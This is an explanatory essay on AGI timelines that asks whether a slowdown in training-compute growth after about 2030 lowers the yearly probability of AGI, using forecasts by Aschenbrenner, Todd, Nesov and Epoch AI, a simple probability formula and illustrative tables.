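# Does slower, steady compute growth remove the predicted drop in the yearly probability of AGI?

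## What is the predicted drop in the yearly probability of AGI?

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do almost all cognitive tasks at least as well as people. Forecasts of when it will arrive can be broken down into yearly probabilities. A yearly probability of 5% for 2031 means a 5% chance that AGI arrives during 2031. Some well-known forecasters expect the yearly probability to be high until about 2030 and then drop, because the computing power behind AI has grown about fourfold a year and cannot keep growing that fast for much longer. Others reply that growth will slow but not stop, so the drop might be small. Judging that reply requires knowing what the forecasters predict, because their slogans do not match their figures.

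*Compute* means the calculations that go into training or running AI, measured in FLOP (single arithmetic operations). Situational Awareness' *From GPT-4 to AGI*, a 2024 essay by the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner, estimates that GPT-4, the language model OpenAI released in 2023, took between 8 × 10²⁴ and 4 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train. An *order of magnitude* (OOM) is a factor of ten. Fourfold growth a year is 0.60 OOM a year, or a full OOM in about 20 months.

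*Effective compute* is compute multiplied by the gain from better algorithms. Benjamin Todd, a co-founder of the careers charity 80,000 Hours, estimates in *Will we have AGI by 2030?* that training compute grows about fourfold a year and that better algorithms make each unit three times as effective, so effective compute grows twelvefold a year. The *compute requirement* is the unknown amount of effective compute at which AGI becomes possible. A forecaster describes it with a probability distribution over orders of magnitude (OOMs), for example by putting 10% on each of ten successive OOMs. The range has to be wide. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, estimated the compute of a human lifetime at perhaps 3 × 10²³ FLOP in a comment on an essay at the Dwarkesh Podcast (2025). GPT-4's training used more than that, but AI systems learn less from each example than people do, so the requirement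 for AI may be many OOMs higher.

### Aschenbrenner: "this decade or bust"

Aschenbrenner used to doubt forecasts that put AGI in the 2020s. He thought it was a common fallacy to give so much probability to one's own decade, and that people who don't know what AGI takes should spread their probability thinly over many decades. He now thinks they should spread it over orders of magnitude (OOMs) of effective compute, because they don't know how much AGI takes. The probability of AGI in a given year then depends on how many OOMs AI developers cross that year, so a decade of very fast growth gets a large share even if it isn't special in any other way.

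By his count, training compute had grown by about 0.5 orders of magnitude (OOMs) a year for a decade and a half, and algorithms had added about another 0.5 a year. For the four years from GPT-4 to the end of 2027, he expected two to three OOMs from larger computers and one to three from algorithms, with a best guess of about five in total. That is a 100,000-fold increase, about the size of the step from GPT-2 (2019) to GPT-4. This count excludes what he calls "unhobbling", the gains from giving a model tools, memory or time to reason. For the whole decade he expected more than ten OOMs, which he compared with the 1 to 1.5 OOMs a decade that Moore's law, the long-running trend in chip performance, gave at its fastest.

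If AGI were equally likely to arrive during each OOM of progress, this decade's ten OOMs would give it seven to ten times the probability of a decade at the pace of Moore's law, which adds 1 to 1.5 OOMs. This somewhat overstates the difference, because the ten OOMs include better algorithms and Moore's law covers only chips. Compute alone grows by 0.5 OOM a year, which is still three to five times as fast as Moore's law.

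Aschenbrenner expects progress to slow in the 2030s because developers are now making gains they can make only once. People once thought it outrageous to spend a million dollars on a single model, but he expected computing clusters worth $100 billion or even $1 trillion by 2030. After that, he argued, budgets can grow only as fast as the economy, about 2% a year, and another tenfold rise would take more than a century. Chips improved faster than Moore's law because designers adapted them to AI, moving from general processors to graphics processors and from 32-bit or 64-bit numbers to 8-bit ones. Once chips are built only for AI, little of this gain is left. Algorithms improved because companies invested heavily and hired researchers, but hiring slows once most of the gifted people already work on AI. He expects algorithms to keep improving, but more slowly, and he calls this the most uncertain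 part of the forecast.

None of this implies that progress will stop. Aschenbrenner uses "bust" only in the addendum's heading. In the body he writes that progress will be "multiples slower" after the early 2030s and that AGI "might be a long way out" if the present scale-up does not reach it. His ceiling on spending also looks less firm than it did in 2024. Todd notes that frontier AI companies now take in about $100 billion a year and that their revenue has more than tripled each year, so even a training build-out costing trillions could become affordable. The case for a slowdown now depends more on the physical supply of chips than on money.

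Dwarkesh Patel, host of the Dwarkesh Podcast, put the argument more sharply in a June 2025 essay. He wrote that training compute cannot keep growing fourfold a year beyond this decade, whether one looks at chips, power or the share of GDP, and that the easy gains in algorithmic progress will be used up by then, "so the yearly probability of AGI craters". In the same paragraph he repeats "this decade or bust", then adds in brackets that "more like lower marginal probability per year" is the accurate but less catchy version. His own forecast fits that milder version. He gives even odds that by 2032 AI will learn on the job as well as a person does in any white-collar work, which leaves half of his probability for years after the drop is supposed to have begun.

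### Todd's version, as updated in October 2026

Todd's article, first published in March 2025 and revised in October 2026, is the fullest recent statement of the predicted drop. He defines AGI as a system that does almost all cognitive tasks *better* than humans, which is slightly more demanding than the definition used here.

He distinguishes two growth rates. The total compute available for training and running AI grows about threefold a year, because spending on AI chips doubles each year and the chips become about 1.6 times as efficient. Training compute grows about fourfold a year, because developers have given training runs a rising share of the total. That share cannot rise forever, so the faster rate cannot last even if chip supply keeps growing as it has. Reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for correct answers, has already reached a similar limit within training. It took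 a tiny fraction of training compute in 2024, so it could grow much faster than the rest. It now takes the majority and can grow only as fast as training compute does.

Epoch AI's *AI 2030* projects growth in compute, investment and energy continuing to 2030. Todd expects the drivers of progress to hold until at least 2028, then run into limits sometime in 2028–2032. AI chips already take up about half of the most advanced production capacity at TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes all the leading ones. After one more doubling, supply would depend on how fast TSMC can build new factories. At current chip sales, AI would use 4% or more of US electricity by 2028, and a further tenfold expansion would need 40% or more. OpenAI grew from about 300 employees in 2021 to about 3,000 in March 2025, and a research workforce that has to double every one to three years would eventually run out of people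 to hire.

In Todd's account, either AI earns enough money and does enough of the research itself to push past these limits, or progress slows. He writes that if AI capable of contributing to AI research has not arrived before 2028–2032, the annual probability of reaching it "decreases substantially". This is the most careful statement of the predicted drop, and it concerns a milestone that may well come before AGI.

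Todd then writes in 80,000 Hours that progress will "slow more gradually" rather than halt suddenly. He cites others' forecasts, including the model in Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times*, in which data centres and chip factories take longer to build as they get larger. He estimates that if chip production became the binding limit, progress that used to take two years would take three to five. That is 40% to 67% of the old pace.

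### What the 40/30/30 split implies

Absent a major pause, Todd also puts very roughly 40% on a fast scenario, in which AI with transformative effects arrives within the next few years; 30% on a medium one, in which it has not arrived by 2029 but does before 2036; and 30% on everything else, including a long wait. He loosely treats transformative AI as AGI. Dividing a scenario's probability by the length of its period gives a yearly rate. For this, the table assumes that the fast scenario runs from October 2026 to the end of 2029 and the medium one from 2030 to the end of 2035. The last column gives the conditional yearly probability, which is the chance that AGI arrives in a given year if it has not arrived before, assuming that this chance is constant within each period.

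| Period (dates assumed) | Todd's probability | Points per year | Conditional yearly probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2026 to end of 2029 (3.25 years) | 40% | 12.3 | 14.5% |
| 2030 to end of 2035 (6 years) | 30% | 5.0 | 10.9% |

The yearly probability falls by somewhat more than half, from about 12 percentage points to 5. If 2026 counts as a full year, it falls by exactly half, from 10 points to 5. If "by 2029" means the start of that year, it falls more steeply, from about 18 points to 4, but still doesn't collapse. The remaining 30% has no end date. Spread over the twenty years from 2036, it would come to at most 1.5 points a year, since some of it may cover the possibility that AGI never arrives.

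Part of the fall in yearly probability has nothing to do with compute. Todd's forecast places 40 of its 100 points by the end of 2029, which leaves fewer for later years. Even if the conditional probability had stayed at 14.5%, the years 2030–2035 would have received an average of only about 6 points each. With these dates, the slowdown accounts for the difference between 6 points and 5, and the conditional probability drops by about a quarter. With the earlier cut-off it roughly halves, from 20% to 9%. Both drops are more gradual than the cliff a reader might picture from "decreases substantially".

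Todd's split between scenarios is too uncertain to settle how big the drop is. He asks readers not to quote the exact figures in the chart accompanying his argument, and he says that his split can move by 25 percentage points depending on the day. Moving 25 points from the fast scenario to the medium one makes the yearly probability rise after 2029, from 4.6 points to 9.2, instead of falling. His split does show that a forecaster can believe in the bottlenecks and still give AGI a substantial chance of arriving in the early 2030s.

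Forecasters also disagree about how high the yearly probability is before any drop. The philosopher Toby Ord told Robert Wiblin that his median date for transformative AI is 2038, by which he means AI able to take over the world and at least double the pace of science. He does not rule it out within nine months. Counting from late 2026, a 2038 median averages roughly 4 percentage points a year, about a third of Todd's rate up to 2029, so the yearly probability in a forecast like Ord's has much less room to fall.

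### Three claims under one slogan

"This decade or bust" conflates three claims about the yearly probability: that it falls to near zero, that it falls suddenly, and that it settles at a lower level than before. Each claim needs different evidence, and slower, steady compute growth affects each one differently.

The yearly probability of AGI would fall to near zero only if effective compute stopped growing, or if a forecaster were almost sure that AGI needs either an amount of compute developers will have reached by 2030 or one far out of reach. None of the three writers predicts such a fall except in a slogan. A hard stall, in which compute stops growing altogether, would come closest to producing it, though better algorithms could still add effective compute. A taper, in which growth slows over several years to a lower, steady rate, would not produce it, because developers would keep reaching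 new orders of magnitude of compute and every year would carry some probability of AGI. Even Vladimir Nesov's pessimistic estimate in *Slowdown After 2028* has training compute growing 1.4-fold a year once funding stops rising, down from 3.55-fold.

The word "craters" suggests a sudden fall, which requires compute growth to break within a year or two and AI progress to slow at once. A taper removes the break by definition, and there is some reason to doubt that progress would slow quickly even after a sharp slowdown in compute growth. One commenter on Nesov's post expects that if compute growth slowed greatly by 2029, progress would not be obviously slower until about 2031 or 2032, because companies take time to learn how to use the computers they already have. The commenter also guesses, with low confidence, that if all growth in compute and hiring stopped, the pace of algorithmic progress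 would take two or three years to halve. If so, the yearly probability would decline gradually even after a hard stall.

Todd claims that the yearly probability settles at a lower level, and Patel's bracket amounts to the same claim. A taper doesn't rebut it, because a taper still ends at a lower rate of growth. Fourfold growth in compute crosses 0.60 OOM a year, twofold growth 0.30 and 1.3-fold growth 0.11. Counting only compute, and assuming the probability for the compute requirement is spread evenly over the OOMs, the yearly probability would fall to half its old level with twofold growth and to under a fifth with 1.3-fold growth. To prevent the drop, either algorithms would have to improve faster as compute slows, or the OOMs further up the scale would each have to hold more probability than the ones developers are crossing now.

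## How does compute growth turn into a yearly probability?

The halving of the yearly probability under twofold growth comes from a short formula that combines a forecaster's belief about how much compute AGI takes with a projection of how much compute developers will have.

### The formula

The *frontier*, x(t), is the compute of the largest training run up to time t, counted in OOMs. If that run used 10²⁷ FLOP, the frontier is 27. The *cumulative distribution* of the compute requirement, F(x), is the probability that the requirement is x or lower. It starts at 0, where the forecaster is sure that AGI is out of reach, and rises towards 1 as x grows.

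Suppose that AGI arrives as soon as the frontier reaches the requirement. The probability that it has arrived by time t is then F(x(t)), and the yearly probability is whatever F gains during the year:

yearly probability = F(x(t+1)) − F(x(t))

Suppose a forecaster thinks there is a 30% chance that the requirement is 28 or lower and a 36% chance that it is 28.6 or lower. In a year when the frontier moves from 28 to 28.6, the yearly probability is 6%.

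The formula is easier to work with in terms of the *density* f(x), which is the amount of probability per OOM near x. Over a step short enough for f to stay roughly constant,

yearly probability ≈ f(x(t)) × OOMs added during the year

Slower compute growth reduces only the second factor. The first factor depends on where the forecaster thinks the requirement lies, and it can rise or fall as the frontier moves up. The simplest case is a flat distribution, in which f is the same at every OOM.

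Epoch AI built this relation into a simulation in 2023. Each run draws one path each for training spending, the price of computing and algorithmic progress, along with a requirement for effective compute. Transformative AI, which Epoch defines as AI that would bring a change comparable to the industrial revolution if widely deployed, counts as achievable once effective compute exceeds the requirement. Its probability by a given year is the share of runs in which that has happened. Epoch's figure is therefore F(x(t)) averaged over many paths of the frontier.

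All of this assumes that some amount of compute is enough to produce AGI. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) similarly points out that people who build models benchmarked to the human brain's computing capacity assume, but do not demonstrate, that matching it leads to AGI. A forecaster who suspects that AI lacks something other than scale can still use the formula, but should place part of the probability beyond any level of compute that developers could reach.

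We hold algorithms fixed for now, so x(t) counts only training compute. Steady algorithmic progress would add the same number of OOMs each year, so a given slowdown in compute growth would reduce total growth by a smaller proportion.

### From growth rates to OOMs

The number of OOMs added each year is the base-10 logarithm of the yearly growth factor. Fourfold growth adds log₁₀ 4 = 0.60 OOM a year, twofold growth adds log₁₀ 2 = 0.30, and no growth adds log₁₀ 1 = 0.

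Measuring growth in OOMs lets us add up the contributions from each source. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) estimates that compute per dollar has improved about 1.5-fold a year over six decades, and that spending on hardware has grown roughly 2.5-fold a year over the past decade. These rates equal 0.18 and 0.40 OOM a year, which add up to 0.58, close to the 0.60 of fourfold growth. If spending stopped growing and compute per dollar kept improving at the same pace, compute would still grow by 0.18 OOM a year.

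Forecasters count compute in OOMs because AI has improved roughly in step with them. Todd notes in 80,000 Hours that each tenfold increase in training compute has brought a steady gain across many tasks and benchmarks. If a forecaster instead spread the probability of AGI evenly over FLOP, up to a level ten OOMs above the frontier, the last OOM would hold 90% of it and the first about a billionth, so AGI would look almost impossible until the end of the range.

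### A worked example

Carl Shulman, a researcher whose earlier work fed into Open Philanthropy's models of AI progress, gave the reasoning for spreading probability evenly over orders of magnitude of compute on the Dwarkesh Podcast in 2023. He argued that developers probably could not have built AGI with the compute of a fruit fly living for one minute, and he found it very implausible that they would need as much as a brute-force rerun of evolution. The requirement lies somewhere in between, and a person with no further information should give each order of magnitude in that range about the same weight.

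Shulman then reasoned as Aschenbrenner later did, giving each period a share of the probability in proportion to the OOMs crossed in it. He expected the current scale-up to cover about half of the remaining distance in roughly ten years, so by this reasoning that decade should get about half of his probability, assuming people ever build AGI.

The same reasoning works after 2030. Suppose AGI has not arrived by the end of 2030, and a forecaster spreads the probability of reaching it evenly over the next ten OOMs of training compute. Each OOM then gets 10 percentage points, so the yearly probability for 2031 is 10 points times the number of OOMs developers add that year.

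| Compute growth a year | OOMs added a year | Years to add one OOM | Yearly probability of AGI | Drop from fourfold growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4x | 0.60 | 1.7 | 6.0% | none |
| 3x | 0.48 | 2.1 | 4.8% | 21% |
| 2x | 0.30 | 3.3 | 3.0% | 50% |
| 1.5x | 0.18 | 5.7 | 1.8% | 71% |
| 1.3x | 0.11 | 8.8 | 1.1% | 81% |
| No growth (hard stall) | 0 | never | 0% | 100% |

The yearly probabilities are only illustrative. Nobody knows whether the requirement lies within ten OOMs of the 2030 frontier, and few forecasters would give each of those OOMs exactly the same weight.

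The last column depends on fewer assumptions. On a flat distribution, f is the same before and after the slowdown and cancels out, so the yearly probability falls by the same percentage as the OOMs added per year. The width of the range doesn't affect that percentage. A forecaster who spreads the requirement over five OOMs gets 12% at fourfold growth and 6% at twofold growth, and one who spreads it over twenty gets 3% and 1.5%, so the yearly probability halves for both. If growth tapers from fourfold to 1.3-fold, the yearly probability falls by 81%, which is most of the drop a hard stall would cause.

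The logarithm also appears in a model with no upper limit on the requirement. Tom Davidson's report on AI timelines, explained in Epoch AI's *Grokking “Semi-informative priors over AI timelines”* (2022), treats the development of AGI as a series of trials with the same unknown chance of success. In one version, each 1% increase in the largest amount of compute used on an AI system counts as a trial. Fourfold growth gives 139 trials a year, twofold growth 70 and 1.3-fold growth 26. Compared with fourfold growth, the slower rates give 50% and 81% fewer trials, which matches the drops in yearly probability on the flat distribution.

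The zero for a hard stall depends more heavily on the formula's assumptions. If AGI arrives the moment the frontier reaches the requirement, another year at the same level of compute adds no chance of success. The commenter on Nesov's post, who expects AI progress to outlast a compute slowdown by two or three years, would dispute that. Epoch AI also made a different assumption in one step of its simulation. To account for nobody having built transformative AI with about 10²⁵ FLOP, Epoch assumed that its arrival rate follows a power law in the scale of training, with an exponent of 0.3, so a run ten times as large roughly doubles the rate. Under that assumption, a stall would keep the arrival rate constant, and the yearly probability would stay above zero. Epoch used the power law only to adjust its distribution of requirements, and picked the exponent to smooth the adjustment, so it is not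 a measurement of how much time alone contributes.

### Why "still doubling every year" sounds like more than it is

A forecaster who expects compute growth to taper to one doubling a year is predicting a sharp slowdown. *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (2026) reports that the training compute of frontier models doubled every five to six months between 2010 and 2024. That is 4-fold to 5.3-fold growth a year, or 0.60 to 0.72 OOMs. Doubling once a year would add only 0.30 OOMs, which is 50% to 58% less.

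The phrase is misleading because it suggests an amount of compute. According to the same paper, each doubling brings as much growth as the entire history before it. Going from a run of 10²⁸ FLOP to one of 2 × 10²⁸ adds 10²⁸ FLOP, but on the flat distribution in the worked example, that step adds 3 percentage points of probability, the same as every other doubling in the range.

Lower growth rates can also mislead. Growth of 30% a year would be very fast for a national economy, but at that rate compute takes almost nine years to rise tenfold. Over a decade, fourfold yearly growth multiplies compute by about a million, twofold growth by about a thousand, and 1.3-fold growth by 14. Equal reductions in the growth factor also lower the yearly probability by different amounts. Going from fourfold to threefold growth removes 21% of the yearly probability at fourfold growth, going from threefold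 to twofold removes another 29%, and going from twofold to no growth removes the remaining half.

*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) uses a similar proportion to project AI time horizons. A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled person needs, that it completes at a stated success rate. METR, which evaluates AI models, tracks this measure. The paper divides past growth in the time horizon by past growth in compute, then multiplies the result by projected compute growth. If the horizon doubles every four months, as Todd estimates it has since 2024, halving the OOMs of compute added each year would lengthen the doubling time to eight months. The equation has no separate term for algorithms that keep improving at their old pace, so in the projection all progress slows along with compute.

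### Yearly and conditional yearly probability

The 6.0% in the worked example is the chance of AGI in 2031 if it has not arrived by the end of 2030. Suppose a forecaster in 2026 sees a 40% chance that it will already have arrived by then. For that forecaster, the yearly probability of AGI in 2031 is 60% of 6.0%, or 3.6%. With twofold growth it is 1.8%, and with 1.3-fold growth 0.7%. The 3.6% and the 6.0% come from the same beliefs about the same year. The first is the yearly probability, and the second is the conditional yearly probability:

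conditional yearly probability = [F(x(t+1)) − F(x(t))] ÷ [1 − F(x(t))]

The denominator is the chance that AGI has not arrived before the year begins. In the example it is 60%, and dividing 3.6% by 60% gives back 6.0%.

Writers often leave out the condition that AGI has not already arrived. Davidson's *Semi-Informative Priors Over AI Timelines*, a Coefficient Giving report, gives a probability of AGI by 2036. Davidson explains that this is strictly the probability given that AGI had not arrived by 2020, then uses the shorter notation throughout. Leaving out the condition does little harm when we already know it is true. It matters much more for a claim about 2031, because nobody in 2026 knows whether AGI will have arrived by then.

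Part of the fall in Todd's forecast had nothing to do with compute. To isolate that part, suppose the conditional probability, meaning the chance of AGI in a given year if it hasn't arrived earlier, is 12% in every year from 2027. Epoch AI explains that a forecaster can turn conditional figures into a total by multiplying together each year's chance of *no* AGI and subtracting the result from one. Four years at 12% give 1 − 0.88⁴, or 40% by the end of 2030. Because AGI may already have arrived, the yearly probability falls from 12% in 2027 to 8.2% in 2030 and 7.2% in 2031, a drop of two-fifths without any slowdown in compute growth.

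Epoch's 2023 simulation is an example of how the two measures can differ. With its default settings, now out of date, it gives a 57% probability of transformative AI by 2030 and 85% by 2050. Simulated spending on training grows more slowly as it nears a limit set as a share of world output. The yearly probability averages about 8 percentage points over the seven years to 2030 and 1.4 points over the next twenty, a drop of more than 80%. The conditional yearly probability, if constant within each period, falls by just over half, from about 11% to 5%.

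To measure how much the yearly probability of AGI falls when compute growth slows, a forecaster can compare probabilities conditional on AGI not having arrived earlier, or compare two growth rates in the same year. Either way, the 40% chance of earlier arrival doesn't affect the comparison. In 2031, the yearly probability at twofold growth is half of what it is at fourfold growth, whether the figures are conditional (3.0% and 6.0%) or unconditional (1.8% and 3.6%).

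### Why the conditional probability creeps up

On a flat distribution, the conditional yearly probability rises slowly even if compute grows at a constant rate. When developers cross the first of the ten OOMs without reaching AGI, the forecaster can rule out a requirement in that OOM and spread the probability over the other nine, so each holds 11.1% instead of 10%. After five OOMs without AGI, each of the remaining five holds 20%. Developers cross the same number of OOMs every year, so the yearly probability rises as each remaining OOM becomes more likely to contain the requirement.

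| Compute growth a year | Conditional probability in 2031 | In 2035 | In 2040 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4x | 6.0% | 7.9% | 13.1% |
| 2x | 3.0% | 3.4% | 4.1% |
| 1.5x | 1.8% | 1.9% | 2.1% |
| 1.3x | 1.1% | 1.2% | 1.3% |
| No growth (hard stall) | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The conditional probability rises most slowly where compute growth is slowest, because developers eliminate fewer OOMs each year. This rise does little to offset the drop. At twofold growth, the conditional probability returns to 6.0% only when half of the ten OOMs are eliminated, which takes almost 17 years, until about 2047. At 1.3-fold growth, returning to 6.0% takes 71 years.

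Part of the rise comes from assuming that the compute requirement lies within ten OOMs, which makes AGI eventually certain if compute keeps growing. Most forecasters are less confident than that. Suppose a forecaster puts 20% on AGI needing far more compute or compute alone never producing it. The other 80%, spread evenly over the ten OOMs, gives each OOM 8 percentage points. If compute grows fourfold a year, the conditional probability then climbs from 4.8% in 2031 to 8.5% in 2040.

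Davidson instead starts with a guess at the chance of success per trial and lowers it after every failure, since each failure suggests that AGI is harder than he thought. How fast it falls depends on his confidence in the initial guess, which he expresses as a number of imaginary past successes. In Epoch AI's example, a chance of 1 in 100 backed by one imaginary success drops to 1 in 200 after a hundred failed trials. With ten imaginary successes, it drops only to 1 in 110. With a flat distribution, the forecaster knows how many OOMs remain and rules them out one by one. Davidson does not assume an end to the range, so each year without AGI makes success in the next year look less likely, even if compute keeps growing at the same rate.

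## Will compute growth stall or taper, and to what rate?

Compute growth has slowed from its 2023 peak but is still well above the rates forecasters expect for the 2030s. The size of the slowdown depends on the measure, because yearly chip sales, the total stock of chips and the compute used in the largest training run grow at different rates.

### How fast compute is growing now

Isabel Juniewicz and Josh You of Epoch AI estimated in October 2026 that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from roughly sixfold in 2023, when ChatGPT set off a rush for Nvidia's new H100 chip. They see some sign of a further slowdown since 2024, but it is not statistically significant and may only be a lull before Nvidia's next chip generation, Rubin, shows up in its sales. Sales can jump between generations. According to Epoch AI's *AI chips*,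 the computing power of the Google AI chips that Broadcom shipped doubled between the second and third quarters of 2026.

Each year's sales add to the stock of chips already installed. In January 2026 Epoch AI estimated that this stock had grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022. The stock has grown faster than sales because so few AI chips existed before the 2023 surge. If sales keep growing 2.5-fold a year, the stock's growth will slow to the same rate.

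Of the three trends, training compute has grown fastest. Epoch AI estimates that the largest language-model training runs have grown about fivefold a year since 2020, with a 90% confidence interval of fourfold to sixfold. The fourfold rate in Todd's and Patel's arguments is at the bottom of that range. The training compute trend is also the least certain of the three, because Epoch has little data on closed models after early 2025.

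| What Epoch AI measures | Period | Growth a year | OOMs a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computing power of new AI chips | 2023 | about 6x | 0.78 |
| Computing power of new AI chips | since 2024 | 2.5x | 0.40 |
| Total stock of AI compute | since 2022 | 3.3x | 0.52 |
| Largest single data centre | since August 2024 | 3.3x | 0.52 |
| OpenAI's total compute | 2024 and 2025 | about 4x | 0.60 |
| Training compute of frontier language models | since 2020 | about 5x | 0.70 |

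Epoch AI reports the data-centre figure as a doubling every seven months, which equals 3.3-fold a year.

The yearly probability of AGI depends on training compute, but most forecasts for the 2030s are of chip sales or the total stock of compute. These forecasts still matter, because training compute can grow faster than the stock only while developers keep raising the share of it they use for a single training run.

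### Why compute has grown faster than chips improve

Better chips explain only about half of the growth in the performance of leading AI supercomputers. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) reports that performance grew 2.5-fold a year, because companies used 1.6 times as many chips each year and each chip was 1.6 times as fast. Hardware costs rose 1.9-fold a year, so a dollar bought only about 1.3 times as much compute as the year before, and the rest of the growth came from higher spending.

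Spending can't keep rising at this pace without help from the wider economy. According to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), the largest cloud companies have raised capital spending by about 70% a year. Total spending on AI chips and data centres will approach an annual rate of $1 trillion in 2026, almost 1% of world output. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* lists a June 2026 projection that the combined capital spending of Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle would exceed their operating cash flow in the third quarter. After that, they would have to borrow, sell shares or draw on savings to keep building.

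AI chips have also taken over production lines that used to make other chips. In a 2025 discussion under Vladimir Nesov's post, one commenter put AI's share of TSMC's leading-edge production at 5–10%. Todd's more recent figure is about half. The two figures may cover different production lines, but a share of one half can double only once more.

The companies that train the largest models have taken a growing share of the world's AI compute. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI and Anthropic together probably had 15–20% of it at the end of 2025. If they start from 20% and quadruple their compute every year while the world's stock triples, their share doubles in 2.5 years and reaches about 80% within five. Their share would have to stop growing sooner if Google, Meta and xAI expanded at the same pace. The share of its compute that each company can use for training is also limited.

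Longer training runs add compute without new chips. Nesov assumed runs of about 3.5 months and expects them to lengthen once hardware improves more slowly. A year-long run would use 3.4 times as much compute on the same machines. Developers can make that gain only once, and it is smaller than one year of fourfold growth.

When all these sources run out, growth depends on how many more chips factories make each year and how much better each chip is.

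### Nesov's calculation

*Slowdown After 2028*, which Nesov wrote in spring 2025, bases its estimate of the slowdown on spending. OpenAI trained GPT-4 in 2022 on about 24,000 Nvidia A100 chips. The leading models of 2024 used about 100,000 H100s, and Nesov expected a site at Abilene, Texas, to hold 400,000 to 500,000 next-generation chips in 2026. That would raise the largest training system's computing power about 160-fold in four years, or 3.55-fold a year.

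Most of that growth came from higher spending. Nesov estimates that between the 2024 and 2026 systems, cost rose 2.35-fold a year and compute per dollar rose 1.42-fold, close to Epoch's long-run trend of 1.39-fold. If cost kept rising at that pace, a leading system would cost about $140 billion in 2028, which he called "borderline plausible", and $770 billion in 2030. He thought investors would not pay the 2030 cost unless AI had already passed major capability thresholds. If spending instead stays at its 2028 level, compute grows only as fast as compute per dollar, about 1.4-fold a year.

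Growth of 3.55-fold a year from 2022 to 2028 multiplies compute by 3.55⁶, or about 2,000 (3.3 OOMs). If growth then slowed to 1.4-fold a year, the next 2,000-fold increase would take between 22 and 23 years (log 2,000 ÷ log 1.4) and arrive around 2050. Growth would fall from 0.55 OOMs a year to 0.15.

The calculation depends on when spending stops rising, and Nesov's date now looks early. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, testified that the company would spend $50 billion on compute in 2026, three times as much as in 2025. Epoch AI's *AI scaling* puts Anthropic's compute spending at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, against $433 million in the whole of 2023. If spending levels off in 2030 instead of 2028, compute grows by another 1.1 orders of magnitude before the slowdown begins, about 0.8 more than it would have grown in those two years at the slower rate. The growth rate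 after the slowdown is the same in both cases.

### The supply-side reply

A forum user called romeo replied to Nesov with a different breakdown. Elsewhere on the forum, romeo writes as a member of the team behind *AI 2027*, a scenario that the AI Futures Project published in 2025. Romeo treated training compute as the product of four quantities: the computing power of each square millimetre of chip, the area of AI chips produced, the share of those chips that one run uses, and the length of the run. For the next three years, romeo expected the first three to grow 1.35-, 1.65- and 1.5-fold a year, which together give about 3.3-fold annual growth, close to Nesov's 3.55.

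After that, the share of chips used by one run stops rising, so it no longer adds to growth. Chip production also grows more slowly, because AI has used up the spare capacity and further growth requires new factories. romeo's middle estimates were that production would grow 1.3-fold a year and efficiency 1.2-fold, or 1.56-fold combined. At that rate, the second 2,000-fold increase takes 17 years.

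romeo suspected that profit margins explained part of the gap. Nvidia charges far more for its chips than they cost to make, and if AI companies stopped raising their budgets, competition should push prices down, so a flat budget would buy more compute. Nesov answered that removable margins make up at most 60% of the cost of a training system. Eliminating them would save 2.8 of his 22.5 years, and only once. If prices fell quickly, the extra compute would also arrive before 2030, which would make the later slowdown look sharper.

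Nesov made a concession on spending. The largest projects of the dot-com boom cost $19–26 billion in today's money, and 25 years later the biggest technology companies each invest about $80 billion a year, three to four times as much. If AI investment grows similarly, a leading training system might cost $840 billion in 2050, and the 2,000-fold increase would arrive by about 2045. romeo agreed, and the two settled on compute growth of roughly 1.55-fold a year between 2028 and 2045. romeo reaches that rate with yearly growth of 1.3-fold in production and 1.2-fold in efficiency, while Nesov uses 1.1-fold in investment and 1.4-fold in compute per dollar.

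In Nesov's scenario, growth would not stay steady at that average rate. He describes "wailing and gnashing of teeth" in the early 2030s, when a slowdown would bankrupt many AI companies, followed by faster growth from a lower base. If that happened, the yearly probability of AGI would fall further in the early 2030s than the average rate implies and recover later. The scenario assumes that reinforcement learning fails to scale and nothing else transforms AI before 2045, which he doesn't particularly expect but can't rule out.

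Todd, commenting on the same post under the username Benjamin_Todd, thought that even 1.4-fold might be too high. Chip designers and manufacturers keep improving compute per dollar by spending more on research every year, which their customers' chip purchases pay for. If those purchases stop growing, research budgets will too, and efficiency gains could fall to near zero. Nesov replied that he used the 1.4-fold trend as an anchor but wasn't confident in it, and that growth would be even slower if the trend broke. He added that spending probably wouldn't flatten completely, because the spread of AI through the economy would support growth for many years.

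romeo defended the trend with figures for its parts. Through 2045, if AGI has not arrived, romeo expects compute per unit of chip area to improve 1.25-fold a year and the area that a dollar buys to grow 1.1-fold, which gives 1.4-fold again. But part of the second factor is a one-time fourfold gain from falling Nvidia margins, and Nesov objected that those margins make up only about a quarter of a data centre's cost.

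### Other forecasts

Yafah Edelman and Anson Ho also predict a slowdown, but for a different reason, in an essay for Epoch AI based on spending up to mid-2025. They argue that investors will expand about tenfold at a time and wait for the returns from each step before paying for the next. Each step takes longer than the last, because a company can buy chips within half a year but needs four to five years for a new leading-edge factory. Their best guess is that each tenfold increase in compute adds about a year to this lead time, though they say the effect could be half as large. OpenAI had about $15 billion worth of compute, growing 2.2-fold a year. At that rate it would have had a trillion-dollar cluster around 2030, but longer lead times delay this to around 2035.

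Spending must grow 1.5-fold a year to go from $15 billion to $1 trillion in ten years. If compute per dollar also improves 1.3- to 1.4-fold a year, compute grows about twofold a year on average, faster at first and more slowly later. Spending has so far outpaced this forecast. OpenAI's compute spending is growing threefold a year, compared with the 2.2-fold that Edelman and Ho started from. Orders placed years ago may explain some of the difference, so their account of the 2030s could still be right.

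Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast*, which underpins a 2026 scenario about Europe's place in AI, is one of the few forecasts to give a growth rate for a particular year. It projects that growth in global AI compute will fall from 3.4-fold a year historically to 2.2-fold today and 1.25-fold by 2031. The slowdown is expected to come from limited chip supply, mainly because of a shortage of the machines that print the finest circuits. Total compute would rise from about 30 gigawatts at the start of 2026 to about 370 by 2031.

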